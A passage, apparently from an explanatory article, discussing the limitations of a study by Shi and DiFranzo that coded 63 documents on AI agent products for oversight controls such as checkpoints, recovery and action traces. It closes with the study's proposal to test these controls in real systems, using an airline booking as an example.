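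These controls may be more common in real products than the low counts suggest. A company may keep its controls private or describe its complaints process in a customer-service policy, and refunds may be irrelevant to a research paper about an agent's abilities. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents with a lot of technical detail, so the sample can't show how common the controls are. One person did most of the coding, and the paper reports no check of whether a second person would have made the same judgments.

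The coding rules may account for some of the gap as well. A document could get full marks for traces by describing a history of the agent's actions. To get full marks for checkpoints, it had to show a pause before a consequential action, and a general promise of human review counted only as partial. The gap is much smaller if partial descriptions are included, with 46 of the 63 documents mentioning checkpoints, 40 mentioning recovery and 60 mentioning traces. However, a vague promise of human review gives a customer little to rely on.

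Testing the products would give better evidence than reading about them. Shi and DiFranzo propose tracing particular actions through real systems to see whether a documented control operates and whether it changes the outcome. For the airline, researchers could make a test booking, have the agent change it, and check whether the second traveller can get the original seat back.
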